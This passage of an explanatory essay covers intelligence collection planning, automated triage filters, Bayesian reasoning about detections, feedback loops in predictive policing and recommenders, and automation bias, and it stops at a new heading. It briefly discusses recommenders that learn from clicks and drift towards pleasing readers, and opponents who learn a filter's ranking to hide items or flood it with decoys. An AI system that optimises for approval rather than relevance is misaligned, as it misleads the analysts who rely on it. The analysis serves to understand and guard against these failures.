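# Analysts' reliance on automated collection and triage, and the teaching of collection planning as judgement under uncertainty

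## How intelligence collection is planned and what has been automated

Intelligence is information that a specialised service gathers and interprets so that a leader can decide with less uncertainty. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst writing for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence) describes it as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to people who can see what they cannot. A minister cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet's meetings, and a military planner cannot walk around an enemy's missile sites, so intelligence services recruit people with access to the meetings, photograph the sites from orbit and intercept messages. This gathering is called collection, and the interpretation that follows is called analysis.

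Both are in short supply. Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025), in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps*, describe how sensor data in large-scale combat overwhelms the intelligence staffs of the US Army's larger formations and makes it hard for them to tell critical information from the rest. Services respond by planning collection, so that they use scarce sensors to gather the information a decision requires, and by automating more of the gathering, sorting and first reading. An analyst then works from what the software passes on, which adds a second delegation beneath the one Martin describes. This second delegation can fail because the analyst accepts a wrong output, or because the software screens out something relevant and the analyst never learns that it existed.

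### From a commander's question to a drone over a rail yard

The US Army's current published manual for planning collection is *Collection Management* (August 2021), which Cline and colleagues cite as the doctrine in force in 2025. It replaced the 2014 edition, *Plan Requirements and Assess Collection*, which sets out the basic division of labour between staffs.

In a hypothetical example of the procedure, a corps commander guards a river border and holds one brigade in reserve. Moving the brigade to the river would take three days and leave another sector thinly defended. The decision depends on whether the neighbouring army is preparing to attack.

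The staff begins by turning that worry into a priority intelligence requirement, a question that a commander or policymaker needs answered to make a particular decision. "Will the neighbour's forces attack across the river within the next ten days?" is a good requirement because it sets a time limit and the commander would move the brigade if the answer were yes. "What are the neighbour's intentions?" is a poor one because no sensor can answer it and no decision depends on it. The commander approves and ranks these questions. GovCIO Media's *Army's New Intel Doctrine Prepares for a Quantum Future* reports that the Army's field manual on intelligence, revised in October 2023, makes driving the intelligence effort part of the commander's job. Cline and colleagues want the staff's intelligence planner involved from the start, since planners know the scheme of manoeuvre best and can tie each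 question to the point when the commander must decide.

The next step is to identify indicators, which Army doctrine defines as information that reflects an adversary's intention or capability to take a specific course of action. A stricter definition is more useful for reasoning. It treats an indicator as something observable that is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Bridging equipment moving towards the river qualifies, and field hospitals setting up near the front or officers losing their leave might too. Tanks on the road outside their barracks are a poor indicator if the neighbour's routine exercises put them there just as often.

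"Bridging equipment moving forward" is still too vague to send anyone to look for. Analysts write what the Army calls specific information requirements, which state what to look for, where and when. An example is "Are there bridging trucks in the rail yard nearest the river between midnight on Tuesday and dawn on Thursday?" Single-source analysts specialise in one kind of material, such as imagery or intercepted signals. Cline and colleagues would have them write these requirements with the collection manager's team, because someone who has never worked with radar images does not know whether they show the difference between a bridging truck and a fuel truck.

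The collection manager then matches requests to collectors. The corps may own a drone that can reach the rail yard, but satellites belong to a national agency, so the manager can only request one. The result is a collection plan, which assigns sources and sensors to questions and sets times, priorities and fallbacks. In this case the drone might fly on Tuesday night, with a request for a radar satellite as a fallback in case of cloud, while a signals unit listens to the railway's dispatchers throughout. Whether each is worth using depends on how much the information it collects could improve the commander's decision.

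Timing limits the plan as much as equipment does. The Army's term for the deadline is the "latest time information is of value". If the attack could come on day ten and the brigade needs three days to move, a report on day eight is useless for this decision. Even day seven is too late, because the staff needs time to process the images and the commander needs time to think.

Under the 2014 edition, the intelligence staff leads the planning and recommends tasks, while the operations staff assigns the collectors, directs them and reassigns them when the situation changes. The obvious reason for this split is that a reconnaissance patrol is also a body of troops that somebody has to protect and may need elsewhere.

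When the drone's images come back, single-source analysts turn them into a report. The fusion cell, whose analysts combine material from all sources, compares the report with its other material on the neighbour's army. Staff who follow current operations monitor whether the collection is useful to the commander, and the fusion cell judges whether the question has been answered. The staff then removes requirements that collection has satisfied, adds new ones and revises the plan. Suppose the images show an empty yard and fresh tracks leading into a wood two kilometres away. The Wednesday flight should then go to the wood. If the trucks turn up there, the commander will soon want to know where the neighbour intends to cross. The Army cautions in the 2014 manual that these functions need not run in sequence, and in practice the staff does several at once.

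Cline and colleagues, drawing on trainers' observations and the Army's lessons-learned publications, say that practice often falls short of this. Staffs hand the whole priority intelligence requirement to one section, often without help from the people who know the plan or the sensors. Questions stay underdeveloped, and staffs update them too seldom as the enemy moves. Cline and colleagues also fault the doctrine, which they say concentrates on the collection manager and neglects the analysts' leaders. They would divide the work by component, with the fusion cell leading on questions and indicators, the single-source analysts writing the specific requests, and the collection manager's team overseeing how the parts fit together. The diagnosis is credible because it comes from people who watch these staffs at work, but the paper doesn't report how often the fault occurs or any trial of the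 remedy.

### Where software does the work

Most of what is publicly known about automation on this path in 2026 comes from one speech. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave it on 9 April at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US organisation concerned with AI and national security. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports the speech, and SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit* summarises the day. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* brought Politico's coverage to a wider readership. Together with the Army's manual, these accounts give a rough picture of what has been automated.

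| Step | What software does | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Automated sensors collect where a staff directs them | U.S. Army |
| Translating and processing | Some of the CIA's 300 or so AI projects cover language translation and data processing | The Decoder |
| Searching and ranking | Tools carry out triage and search by meaning as well as by keyword | SCSP |
| Flagging | Not yet reported in use; the CIA's planned assistants would point out trends for an analyst to review | Defense One |
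| Summarising and drafting | The CIA has generated one report with AI; planned assistants will draft key judgements and edit | Defense One |
| Passing results to forces | Computers deployed near the front connect sensors to weapons in the US Indo-Pacific Command | SCSP |

Triage, in the third row, means sorting incoming items by expected relevance, so that analysts read some first and others not at all. Most of the automation is at or near this step, between the sensor and the analyst. None of the published accounts describes software that chooses the commander's question or decides to move the brigade. People also still recruit and meet human sources, and AI may push that work back towards older methods. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI undermines the security of electronic communications and so gives new relevance to dead drops and brush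 passes, in which an officer and a source exchange material without a conversation.

The most striking item in Ellis's speech was the generated report, the first in the agency's history. How much of it was the machine's work is unclear. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was written with no human involvement, and The Decoder, following Politico, calls it fully autonomous. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls the same report "AI-assisted". Defense One, whose reporter was at the event, says only that the agency used AI to generate it in 2025. A report that software drafted and an analyst checked line by line would be a modest extension of word processing, while one that went to a policymaker without an analyst reading it would be a new kind of intelligence product. Defense One, Semafor and SCSP do not give the report's subject, its readers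 or the checks it went through. It is therefore reasonable to read the news as saying that a report without a human author exists, but its significance is unknown.

Ellis said the CIA plans to build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. Defense One reports that they will draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards (the profession's written rules for sourcing and argument) and help with triage. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That is hard to reconcile with the list of tasks, because a key judgement is the conclusion of an intelligence assessment. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft of it has delegated some of the thinking, even if the analyst makes every later edit. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry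 out multi-step tasks on their own.

The CIA has also cut the time it takes to get new tools to analysts. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026) told technology suppliers in June that buying a new system used to take the agency as long as 24 months, plus at least nine more for the security assessment. He now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and the agency had made nearly 400 in half a year. Ratcliffe spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" and promised to take "smart risks" without waiting for a risk-free approach, but insisted that only people can decide which path to follow. Staff at the Indo-Pacific Command can field tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months, according to SCSP.

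All of this comes from officials with budgets to defend and from former officials, at least one of whom now works for a company in the field. It is good evidence of intent and spending but poor evidence of how well the tools work, since none of the published accounts includes an error rate for triage or the share of incoming material that no analyst ever opens. SCSP records one warning from its speakers about automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, wanted analysts to be free to experiment with the tools as long as unrefined outputs did not reach policymakers.

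### What one detection is worth

In the river example, software might examine the drone's images and flag bridging trucks in the rail yard. How worried the commander should be then depends on three numbers, none of which the flag includes.

The base rate is how common the thing sought is before anyone considers a particular piece of evidence. If the neighbour has turned out to be preparing an attack in 30 of every 100 comparable situations, the analysts start from a probability of 0.3, which statisticians call the prior. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a sensor or filter catches. In this example it is 0.9, so the system flags nine in ten attacks that are in preparation. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant cases that the system wrongly flags, here 0.3.

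Now count. Of 100 such situations, 30 involve preparation for an attack, and the system flags 27 of them. The other 70 do not, and it flags 21 of those as well. That makes 48 flags, of which 27 are right, and 27 divided by 48 is about 0.56. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is the same count in symbols:

P(preparation | flag) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56

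The flag has nearly doubled the probability of an attack, but only to 56 per cent. This figure is the system's precision, the share of flagged items that are relevant. Someone who hears that the system "catches 90 per cent of attack preparations" may well believe that an attack is 90 per cent likely, which confuses recall with precision. Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 3 situations in 100 involved preparation for an attack, a system with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 8 per cent.

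Better image recognition would not necessarily help, because the software detects trucks and the false-positive rate in this example concerns attack preparation. Suppose the software never misidentified a vehicle, but the neighbour brought bridging equipment forward in nine out of ten real preparations and also, for exercises, in three out of ten quiet periods. Recall would still be 0.9, the false-positive rate would still be 0.3, and the commander would still put the probability of attack preparation at 0.56. A supplier's test results usually cover only how well the software recognises trucks. To apply them to the brigade's situation, the analyst has to judge how reliably the trucks indicate attack preparation.

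A second collector can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. The prior of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7. A flag is three times as likely when an attack is in preparation as when it is not (0.9 against 0.3), so it triples the odds to 9 to 7, which is 0.56 again. A flag from an independent source with the same error rates would triple them again, to 27 to 7, or about 0.79. Two reports derived from the same drone image should triple the odds only once, however many analysts have repeated them. Two sensors are also not independent if the same exercise would set off both.

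The absence of a flag is also evidence, provided the system examined the yard. The system misses 3 of the 30 real preparations and raises no flag in 49 of the 70 other situations, so if it examines the yard and raises no flag, the probability of an attack falls from 0.3 to 3 in 52, or about 0.06. In this example, the absence of a flag changes the odds more than a flag does. If cloud kept the drone on the ground, or the images reached a server but neither software nor an analyst examined them for trucks, the commander also receives no flag, but the probability is still 0.3.

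## What a triage filter hides and how it steers later collection

In the river example, the commander knew which rail yard the drone had examined, so could tell an empty yard from an unexamined one. An analyst who works from a triage queue usually can't make that kind of distinction. If the queue contains no report on bridging trucks, there may be no trucks, the software may have scored a report too low, or nobody may have collected one.

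In most filters, software scores each incoming item for relevance and puts those above a threshold into a queue, usually with the highest scores at the top. Analysts read down the queue until they run out of time, which creates a second threshold that nobody may have chosen. Limited reading time has long been a concern. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) noted that the US National Counterterrorism Center was already processing thousands of names of potential terrorists a day, and that the value of this material still depended on the analysts who received it.

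OSINT Combine, a company that sells software and training for intelligence work using public sources, has published a small demonstration of the scoring step. To find hostile narratives about the European Union on the social network X, it used one AI model, Grok, to collect about 100 English-language posts from a 48-hour period, and another, Claude, to score each post from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. On the escalation dimension, a strong complaint scores 1, a call for resistance or abolition scores 2, and talk of riots or force scores 3. Fixed rules turn the scores into a priority. A post with no score above 1 is low priority, a single 2 makes it medium, and any 3 or several 2s make it high. Some combinations, such as calling a named politician a traitor, make it critical whatever the other scores.

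When the company gave ChatGPT the same posts and rules, it rated 32 per cent of the posts high or critical, compared with Claude's 25 per cent. The company reasonably says that two human analysts would also disagree about borderline posts, but on a stream of 100,000 items a day, the same gap would come to 7,000 items. The demonstration had no set of correct answers, so the percentages don't show which model was more accurate. Some filtering also happened before scoring, so a threat written in Hungarian, or one that named a commissioner without mentioning the EU, would never have received a score.

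### The better-looking queue loses more

Suppose 100,000 items arrive each day and 100 of them are relevant. If the team sets a loose threshold, the filter catches 95 per cent of the relevant items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If the team sets a stricter one, the filter catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant items flagged | 95 | 70 |
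| Irrelevant items flagged | 999 | 100 |
| Length of the queue | 1,094 | 170 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 41% |
| Relevant items missed | 5 | 30 |

The stricter setting looks clearly better to the people who read the queue, because two items in five are worth their time instead of one in twelve, and they can finish before lunch. But the number of relevant items lost has risen from 5 to 30, and they can't see that from the queue.

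The usual summary figures do not help either. Accuracy, the share of all items the filter sorts correctly, is 99.0 per cent at the looser setting and 99.9 per cent at the stricter one. A filter that flagged nothing would also be 99.9 per cent accurate, because only one item in a thousand is relevant.

Whether the looser setting is better depends on what the extra relevant items are likely to contain. It adds 924 items, of which 25 are relevant, so the team would have to read about 37 items for each relevant one. At a minute each, the 924 would take over fifteen hours, or about two working days for one analyst. That may be worth doing if a missed item could be a report of bridging trucks, but not if it is likely to be one more account of a speech that everyone has already read. Whoever sets the threshold is making that judgement, whether or not they realise it.

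Suppose the team chooses the looser setting but has time to read only 400 items. If it reads in order of score, it covers the 170 items that the stricter setting would have flagged and then 230 of the next 924. Unless the scores rank items well within that band, those 230 will contain about six relevant ones. The team will then have seen about 76 of the day's 100 relevant items, so the organisation's recall is about 76 per cent, although the software's is 95. Another 19 relevant items sit in the queue, correctly flagged but unread.

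A more sensitive tool can also make its users worse at their own part of the job. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They point out that raising a tool's hit rate usually also raises the number of false prompts. Radiologists want to explain each prompt before they dismiss it, which takes time and attention from their own search of the image. They may then overlook something even if they are not lazy and don't trust the software too much.

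### Looking for what the filter dropped

Analysts discover false alarms in the ordinary course of work, when they open an item and see that it is irrelevant, but they don't discover misses this way because they never open those items. OSINT Combine compares triage to sorting patients in a hospital emergency department, but a patient wrongly sent to the back of the queue can complain or get visibly worse, which alerts staff to the mistake. Nothing similar draws attention to a report that was scored too low.

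The obvious check is to read a random sample of the rejected items. At the stricter setting there are 99,830 of them, and 30 are relevant, which is about one in 3,300. The chance that a single item drawn at random is not one of the 30 is about 0.9997. For a sample of 1,000 items, the chance of finding none of them is:

(1 − 30/99,830)^1,000 ≈ 0.74

So about three times in four, someone who reads a thousand rejected items finds nothing relevant. When 1,000 random draws contain no relevant item, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 rejected items are relevant. In a pile of this size, that could mean some 300 missed items. Since the filter caught only 70, its recall could be as low as 19 per cent, so an empty sample does not show that the filter is missing very little.

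The team would need to read about 10,000 rejected items to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the 30. At a minute each, that is 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of one analyst's time to check one day's rejects. The resulting estimate would still be rough. A sample of that size would contain three relevant items on average. If it contained exactly three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the number missed would run from about 6 to about 88, which puts the filter's recall between 44 and 92 per cent. The team could spread the reading over a month, at about 330 items a day, if it assumed that neither the filter nor the incoming material changed much in that time.

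Missed items are harder to find by sampling when the filter is better. The looser setting misses 5 items among 98,906, and a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 95 times in 100. An analyst would have to read about 45,000 items, close to half the pile, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

Analysts can find some of the misses with less work by reading the items that only just failed. At the stricter setting, the 924 highest-scoring rejects contain 25 of the 30 missed items, while a random 924 from all the rejects would contain 0.3 on average. Any team that suspects its threshold is too strict should start there. But the other five misses scored much lower, among items the filter misread rather than slightly underrated, so reading near the threshold won't find them.

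OSINT Combine gives some idea of what those might be. In its experience, language models take dry sarcasm at face value, miss new or specialised slang, and misjudge replies to conversations they cannot see. It advises having a person check the first 100, 500 or 1,000 items and refine the criteria until the model's scores match the person's. That is sensible for its own demonstration, where a quarter or more of the posts were high priority. But where only one item in a thousand is relevant, a batch of 1,000 will contain no relevant items more than a third of the time. The model's scores can then match the person's almost perfectly on irrelevant material without showing whether the model would recognise a relevant item.

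### Whether the triage trap is a new kind of error

Talbert (2026) makes a stronger claim about this kind of filtering in *The Triage Trap*. He is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, and he writes mainly about targeting. He uses "triage trap" for a way of working in which AI determines which options reach a commander before anyone weighs them. In his opening example, aircraft have minutes of fuel left and software highlights one building. The software has already discarded the other candidates, so the commander can approve or refuse this one but has nothing to compare it with. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, which he takes to be the misweighting of options that a person can see.

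Talbert's best argument is that the usual remedy for automation bias, teaching people when to doubt the machine, can only help with what the machine shows them. An analyst who examined all 170 items in the strict queue with perfect judgement would reject the 100 false ones but still have none of the 30 that the filter missed. More suspicion of flagged items might even make things worse if it led the analyst to reject some of the 70 good ones. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses and alternative targets.

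Talbert's contrast between the triage trap and automation bias doesn't hold up as a matter of definition, though, because researchers have long used "automation bias" for more than the misweighting of visible options. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of psychological experiments, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. Leaving a relevant report unread among the rejects is an omission error by this definition, so Talbert is contrasting the triage trap with commission errors alone.

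Talbert is on firmer ground in distinguishing a filter from the settings in which researchers have studied omission errors. In one of Skitka's experiments, students in a simulated cockpit missed on average 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 for students who had no aid, although a glance at the accurate gauges on the screen would have revealed them. Alberdi and colleagues also assume a user who can see the raw data, as a radiologist can see the whole mammogram with or without the software's marks. Someone reading a triage queue cannot see what the filter left out, so the closer attention that would have helped the students does not help an analyst who is looking at the wrong 170 items.

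It seems better to treat this as a difference of degree, measured by the effort needed to check. Checking a gauge takes a second, a mammogram takes minutes, and a day's rejected reports take weeks. An item that nobody collected cannot be recovered at all. One of Talbert's stories falls in the middle. During a training exercise, software monitoring a hotel's cameras gave a low rank to a feed in which a role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and in a simple disguise. A later cue from another sensor suggested that the person had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. In Talbert's definition the alternative vanishes, but here it had only become harder to find, and the analyst needed a reason to look. If the system had deleted low-ranked footage to save space, the cue would have come too late.

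The triage trap is a severe form of an old kind of error. The name is still useful because people who hear "automation bias" tend to recommend training in scepticism, which is mostly the wrong response here.

### When past finds decide where to look next

People retrain a triage filter largely on the material it selected. If analysts open, rate or confirm only what reaches them, the retraining data contains no corrections for the items the filter wrongly rejected.

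*The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) examines this problem in recommenders, programs that choose items for a person without waiting for a search. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a US research centre that helped fund the paper, has challenged researchers to build a daily intelligence report tailored to each reader. No program can directly observe whether a report was relevant to an analyst's work, so recommenders generally learn from clicks, ratings and similar signals. People tend to click on whatever is near the top of a list. If the software treats those clicks as a sign of quality, it moves the same items up for the next reader, and a whole community of analysts can end up reading the same reports because of an initially arbitrary order.

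Engineers can correct fairly well for an item's position in a list by estimating how often people would have clicked on it elsewhere in the list. Changes in the readers are harder to correct for. If analysts come to care more about what they keep seeing, they will click on items from a narrowing selection because they sincerely prefer them. Stray acknowledges that the evidence for this effect comes largely from simulations whose designers assumed that preferences shift towards whatever people have already seen, and that causal evidence from real platforms is scarce.

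A triage filter also affects later collection, though more slowly, because the people who read the reports help decide what the service gathers next. Stray cites Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer who wrote about the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Pillar compared the subject matter of intelligence to a field of rocks, with too few people to turn over every one. When policymakers kept urging the agencies to look under certain rocks, the agencies did, and the volume of reports that followed made whatever lay there seem a bigger part of the problem than it was. Pillar blamed politics, but Stray argues that a skewed ranking could have the same effect without any politician being involved.

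Collectors and analysts also tend to neglect the same subjects. The Cipher Brief's *Rethinking Concept of Global* describes how US signals and human collection concentrate on the highest priorities, and how the volume of information pushes analysts to do the same. There are therefore few reports on a low-priority country and few analysts who might ask why.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use a deliberately simple case to show how far such a loop can run. A police officer covers two districts. Each morning the officer picks one at random, with odds proportional to the number of crimes on record in each, and adds any crime found that day to the record. A visit turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time in district A and 11 per cent of the time in district B. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would send the officer to B about 52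 per cent of the time, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run this process sends the officer there all the time.

This happens because the number of new crimes on record depends on the crime rate multiplied by the number of visits. If the officer has so far recorded n_A crimes in one district and n_B in the other, the expected share of new records that come from B is:

(0.11 × n_B) / (0.10 × n_A + 0.11 × n_B)

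In a simplified version, the police start with an even split of patrols and then divide each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's finds. In the first year there are 11 finds in B for every 10 in A. In the second year B therefore gets 11 visits for every 10 to A, and the ratio of finds rises to 121 to 100. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth each year, so B has 72 per cent of the patrols after ten years, 92 per cent after 25 and 99 per cent after 50. The model of Ensign and colleagues keeps the old records in the count, which slows the drift but leads to the same result.

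If the two districts have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the early records. When the officer starts with one recorded crime in each district, every final split is equally likely. The police could then spend years sending most of their patrols to one of two identical districts, and their records would appear to justify it.

If the districts were two border valleys and the patrols were drone flights, an analyst who opened the database after some years would find hundreds of confirmed sightings in one valley and a handful in the other. Each entry could be accurate, but unless the database also held the flight schedule, the analyst could not tell from it that the difference came mostly from where the drone had been.

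Information that arrives regardless of where anyone looks, such as crimes that residents report to the police, can limit the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues use estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for two districts of Oakland, California, so the busier district should get 57 per cent of patrols. When only the officers' own discoveries count, it ends up with all of them. Their formula puts its share at about 60 per cent when reports and discoveries have equal weight, but at about 78 per cent when reports have only a tenth of the weight. In intelligence, the equivalents of residents' reports are volunteers who approach an embassy, allied services and the news. An army that is hiding a missile brigade tries to give these sources as little information as it can.

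The proof assumes that a visit reveals crime at the true rate, that records contain only counts and that nobody intervenes. Intelligence staffs are supposed to intervene by revising their questions when commanders' needs change, and experienced collection managers know which places they have been ignoring. The model therefore describes what happens when people let the loop run without intervening, and nobody has published measurements of how close any intelligence service comes to that.

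### What it costs to break the loop

The simplest remedy, proposed by Ensign and colleagues, is to discount finds more heavily in districts that get more attention. If the officer spends 90 per cent of days in one district and 10 per cent in the other, the software should ignore 90 per cent of the finds from the first and 10 per cent of those from the second. With equal crime rates, the two districts then contribute equally to the record. Ensign and colleagues tested this on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system for directing patrols, changing only its input data. Its predictions then fluctuated around the correct ratio, though with a good deal of noise.

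An intelligence service could do the same with its confirmed finds if it recorded where its sensors had looked and found nothing. The method throws away evidence that somebody paid to collect. It also requires at least occasional visits to every area, because weighting cannot make up for a valley the drone never flies over.

Part of the case for paying for those visits comes from insurance. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulate an insurer that investigates whichever claim its model rates as most likely to be fraudulent. Each claim has two characteristics, and the model estimates how strongly each one points to fraud. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, the insurer kept choosing claims with both characteristics at their maximum. It could learn from these how much the two mattered together, but not how much each mattered separately,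 because it never saw one high and the other low. Its estimates settled on wrong values and were still wrong after 1,000 investigations.

Their alternative is to choose claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its score. Suspicious claims still come up most often, but others come up sometimes, and in the same simulation the model found the correct values. The drawback is that the insurer passes over some of the most suspicious claims. Suppose ten claims arrive in a day and the insurer has time to investigate one. The top claim has a 0.5 chance of being fraudulent and the other nine have 0.05 each. Always taking the top claim catches 0.5 frauds a day on average, while the proportional rule catches 0.29. A milder version, which takes the top claim 19 times in 20 and otherwise picks any of the ten at random, catches 0.48, a small loss, but it also does little exploring.

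Revelas and colleagues have not tested their rule on real claims. To do so they would need a set of claims investigated at random, which the usual practice prevents insurers from having. Their rule also benefits from assuming that a single formula links characteristics to fraud everywhere, so that investigating suspicious claims improves its estimates for unsuspicious ones. They compared it with Thompson sampling, a standard method that makes no such assumption. Thompson sampling sorts claims into groups, draws a plausible fraud rate for each group based on the results so far, and investigates the group with the highest draw. Its estimates soon improved for groups with a lot of fraud but stayed poor for those with little. An intelligence service worried about a new kind of threat should probably expect its estimates to stay poor too, because a new threat may not follow the formula that fitted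 the old ones.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random. Thomson Reuters' *Machine learning may improve audit efficiency study finds* reports that Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, asked why the agency needs random audits if machine learning can pick better targets. Henderson, a panellist, replied that without them a model can get stuck oversampling one area. Alan Plumley of the IRS said that the random sample had shrunk by 43 per cent over recent years, as tight budgets reduced audits generally. Random collection is easy to cut because nobody can name the discoveries that are lost, while the remaining targeted work produces results every week.

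Random collection also falls mostly on people and places of no interest. Being put under surveillance for no reason is much more serious than the taxpayer's audit that finds nothing wrong, and the law in many countries forbids a service to collect on individuals without grounds. Random collection is easier to justify for terrain, or for material that the service already holds but has not read.

Stray prefers to give the software a better signal than clicks. People would rate a sample of what it selects, using an existing scale for judging whether intelligence reports meet official analytic standards. Engineers could then train a second model to predict those ratings and use the predictions in the ranking, as YouTube and Facebook do with answers to user surveys. Stray acknowledges that skilled raters are expensive, that it is unclear who would do the work, and that the result could be no less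 biased than a careful human analyst. But raters who see only what the software selected can judge the quality of the selection, not what is missing from it. The scheme would need to include some rejected items, and the sampling arithmetic would then apply to the raters as well.

Letting analysts adjust the ranking takes fewer resources, but few users of commercial systems use such controls, and those who do must first notice that something is wrong. A more promising variant is a button for requesting evidence against the analyst's current view, which software that learns from clicks will not supply unprompted. Richards Heuer, whose method of competing hypotheses is a standard part of analysts' training, advised looking for evidence that would disprove each hypothesis, partly because people do not look for support for an idea they have already dropped.

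### Copies, old entries and opponents who adapt

Even a well-tuned filter can mislead if several of the reports it passes on have one origin. In the river example, a second independent flag raised the probability of an attack from 0.56 to 0.79. Suppose instead that the second flag comes from an allied service that repeats the first report four times in five, and otherwise makes its own observation with the same error rates. After the first flag, the ally will raise one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if an attack is being prepared, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if not. The second flag is therefore only 1.14 times as likely if an attack is being prepared as if not, and it raises the probability of an attack from 0.56 to 0.59. An analyst who mistook five copies of one report for five independent sources would put that probability at 0.99.

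Filters make this mistake easier. Copies of a report resemble one another, so they receive similar scores and cross the threshold together. OSINT Combine lists recurring content among the things that language models detect well, which is useful for tracking a rumour but dangerous if anyone treats recurrence as confirmation. A summary with the phrase "multiple sources report" may have left out whether those sources share an origin. Analysts can avoid the mistake by tracing each report to its origin before counting it, but this is not always possible, because services often conceal a human source's identity from their own analysts.

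Removing duplicates would not have helped in Pillar's example of the rocks. The impression could have been wrong even if every report was independent, because the number of reports reflected how hard the agencies had looked.

Old database entries cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose an analyst correctly recorded in 2019 that a compound housed a rocket unit. In 2026 a search returns the entry because its wording matches the question, and the entry appears in a summary as a present-tense claim that the compound houses a rocket unit. The summary may leave out the field containing the original image's date, or the record may show a recent date because someone corrected the spelling of the village last month. If one in ten such sites changes its use each year, the chance that the entry is still right after seven years is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent.

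The collection loop makes this fault worse. A service's entries are oldest for the places it visits least, so the database is least reliable where the analyst has the fewest other reports to compare with it. Automatically expiring old entries does little to help. Ensign and colleagues used only the latest 180 days of incidents in their PredPol simulation, and they also built a version of their own model in which old records steadily disappeared. Both still produced runaway feedback. When the records of a neglected district expire, no new ones replace them, and the district drops out of the data. It would be better to keep the entry, show the date of the observation, and let the stated probability drift back towards the base rate as the years pass. The site then appears as uncertain, which is a reason to look at it again.

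An opponent can also cause misses deliberately, by keeping what matters below the filter's threshold. Acting on a filter's results reveals something about how it works, since an opponent can try different behaviours and see which ones bring a strike, an arrest or a deleted account. Talbert argues that capable militaries will learn to do this, and offers the hotel exercise as an illustration. It shows that a lowered head and a simple disguise can be enough to lower a camera feed's rank. It doesn't show whether the role-player had worked out what the software looked for, and Talbert doesn't present the story as proof.

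His other example works in the opposite direction. According to open-source accounts of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, one side used decoy artillery and misleading movements to draw the other side's strikes. The attackers lost about half their force while the real threats moved freely. The opponent had learned what ranks high and supplied plenty of it. An opponent can do the same to a reading queue without hiding anything. Suppose it adds 1,000 decoy messages a day, good enough for the strict filter to flag 70 per cent of them. The queue grows from 170 items to 870 and precision falls from 41 per cent to 8. If the team can read 400, and the decoys score as well as the real items, it will see about 32 of the 70 relevant items that the filter caught, so its effective recall falls by more than half.

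Hiding by an opponent also makes recall figures less reliable. A supplier measures recall on past examples that somebody eventually found, and an opponent who adapts will make the next ones look different. The filter may still catch 70 per cent of relevant items overall while catching almost none from the one group that has studied it.

Reading low-ranked items at random gives some protection against deliberate hiding, because an opponent cannot learn which ones the analysts will pick. If analysts read 330 rejected items a day, any particular hidden message has only about one chance in 300 of being among them. An opponent who needs to get just one message through can ignore that risk, but if they must hide thirty a day for a month, the chance that an analyst will read at least one rises to 95 per cent.

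## Experiments on when people follow wrong machine advice

An item that survives the filter reaches an analyst with a score, label or summary attached, and the analyst may accept that output when it is wrong. Psychologists began studying this habit in the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This mental shortcut leads to both the omission errors and the commission errors described earlier. Researchers still use the definition, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes it.

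In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation, as *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recounts. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is ignoring automation that would have helped, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a job without considering the effect on the people who still work alongside the machine.

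### Why people defer

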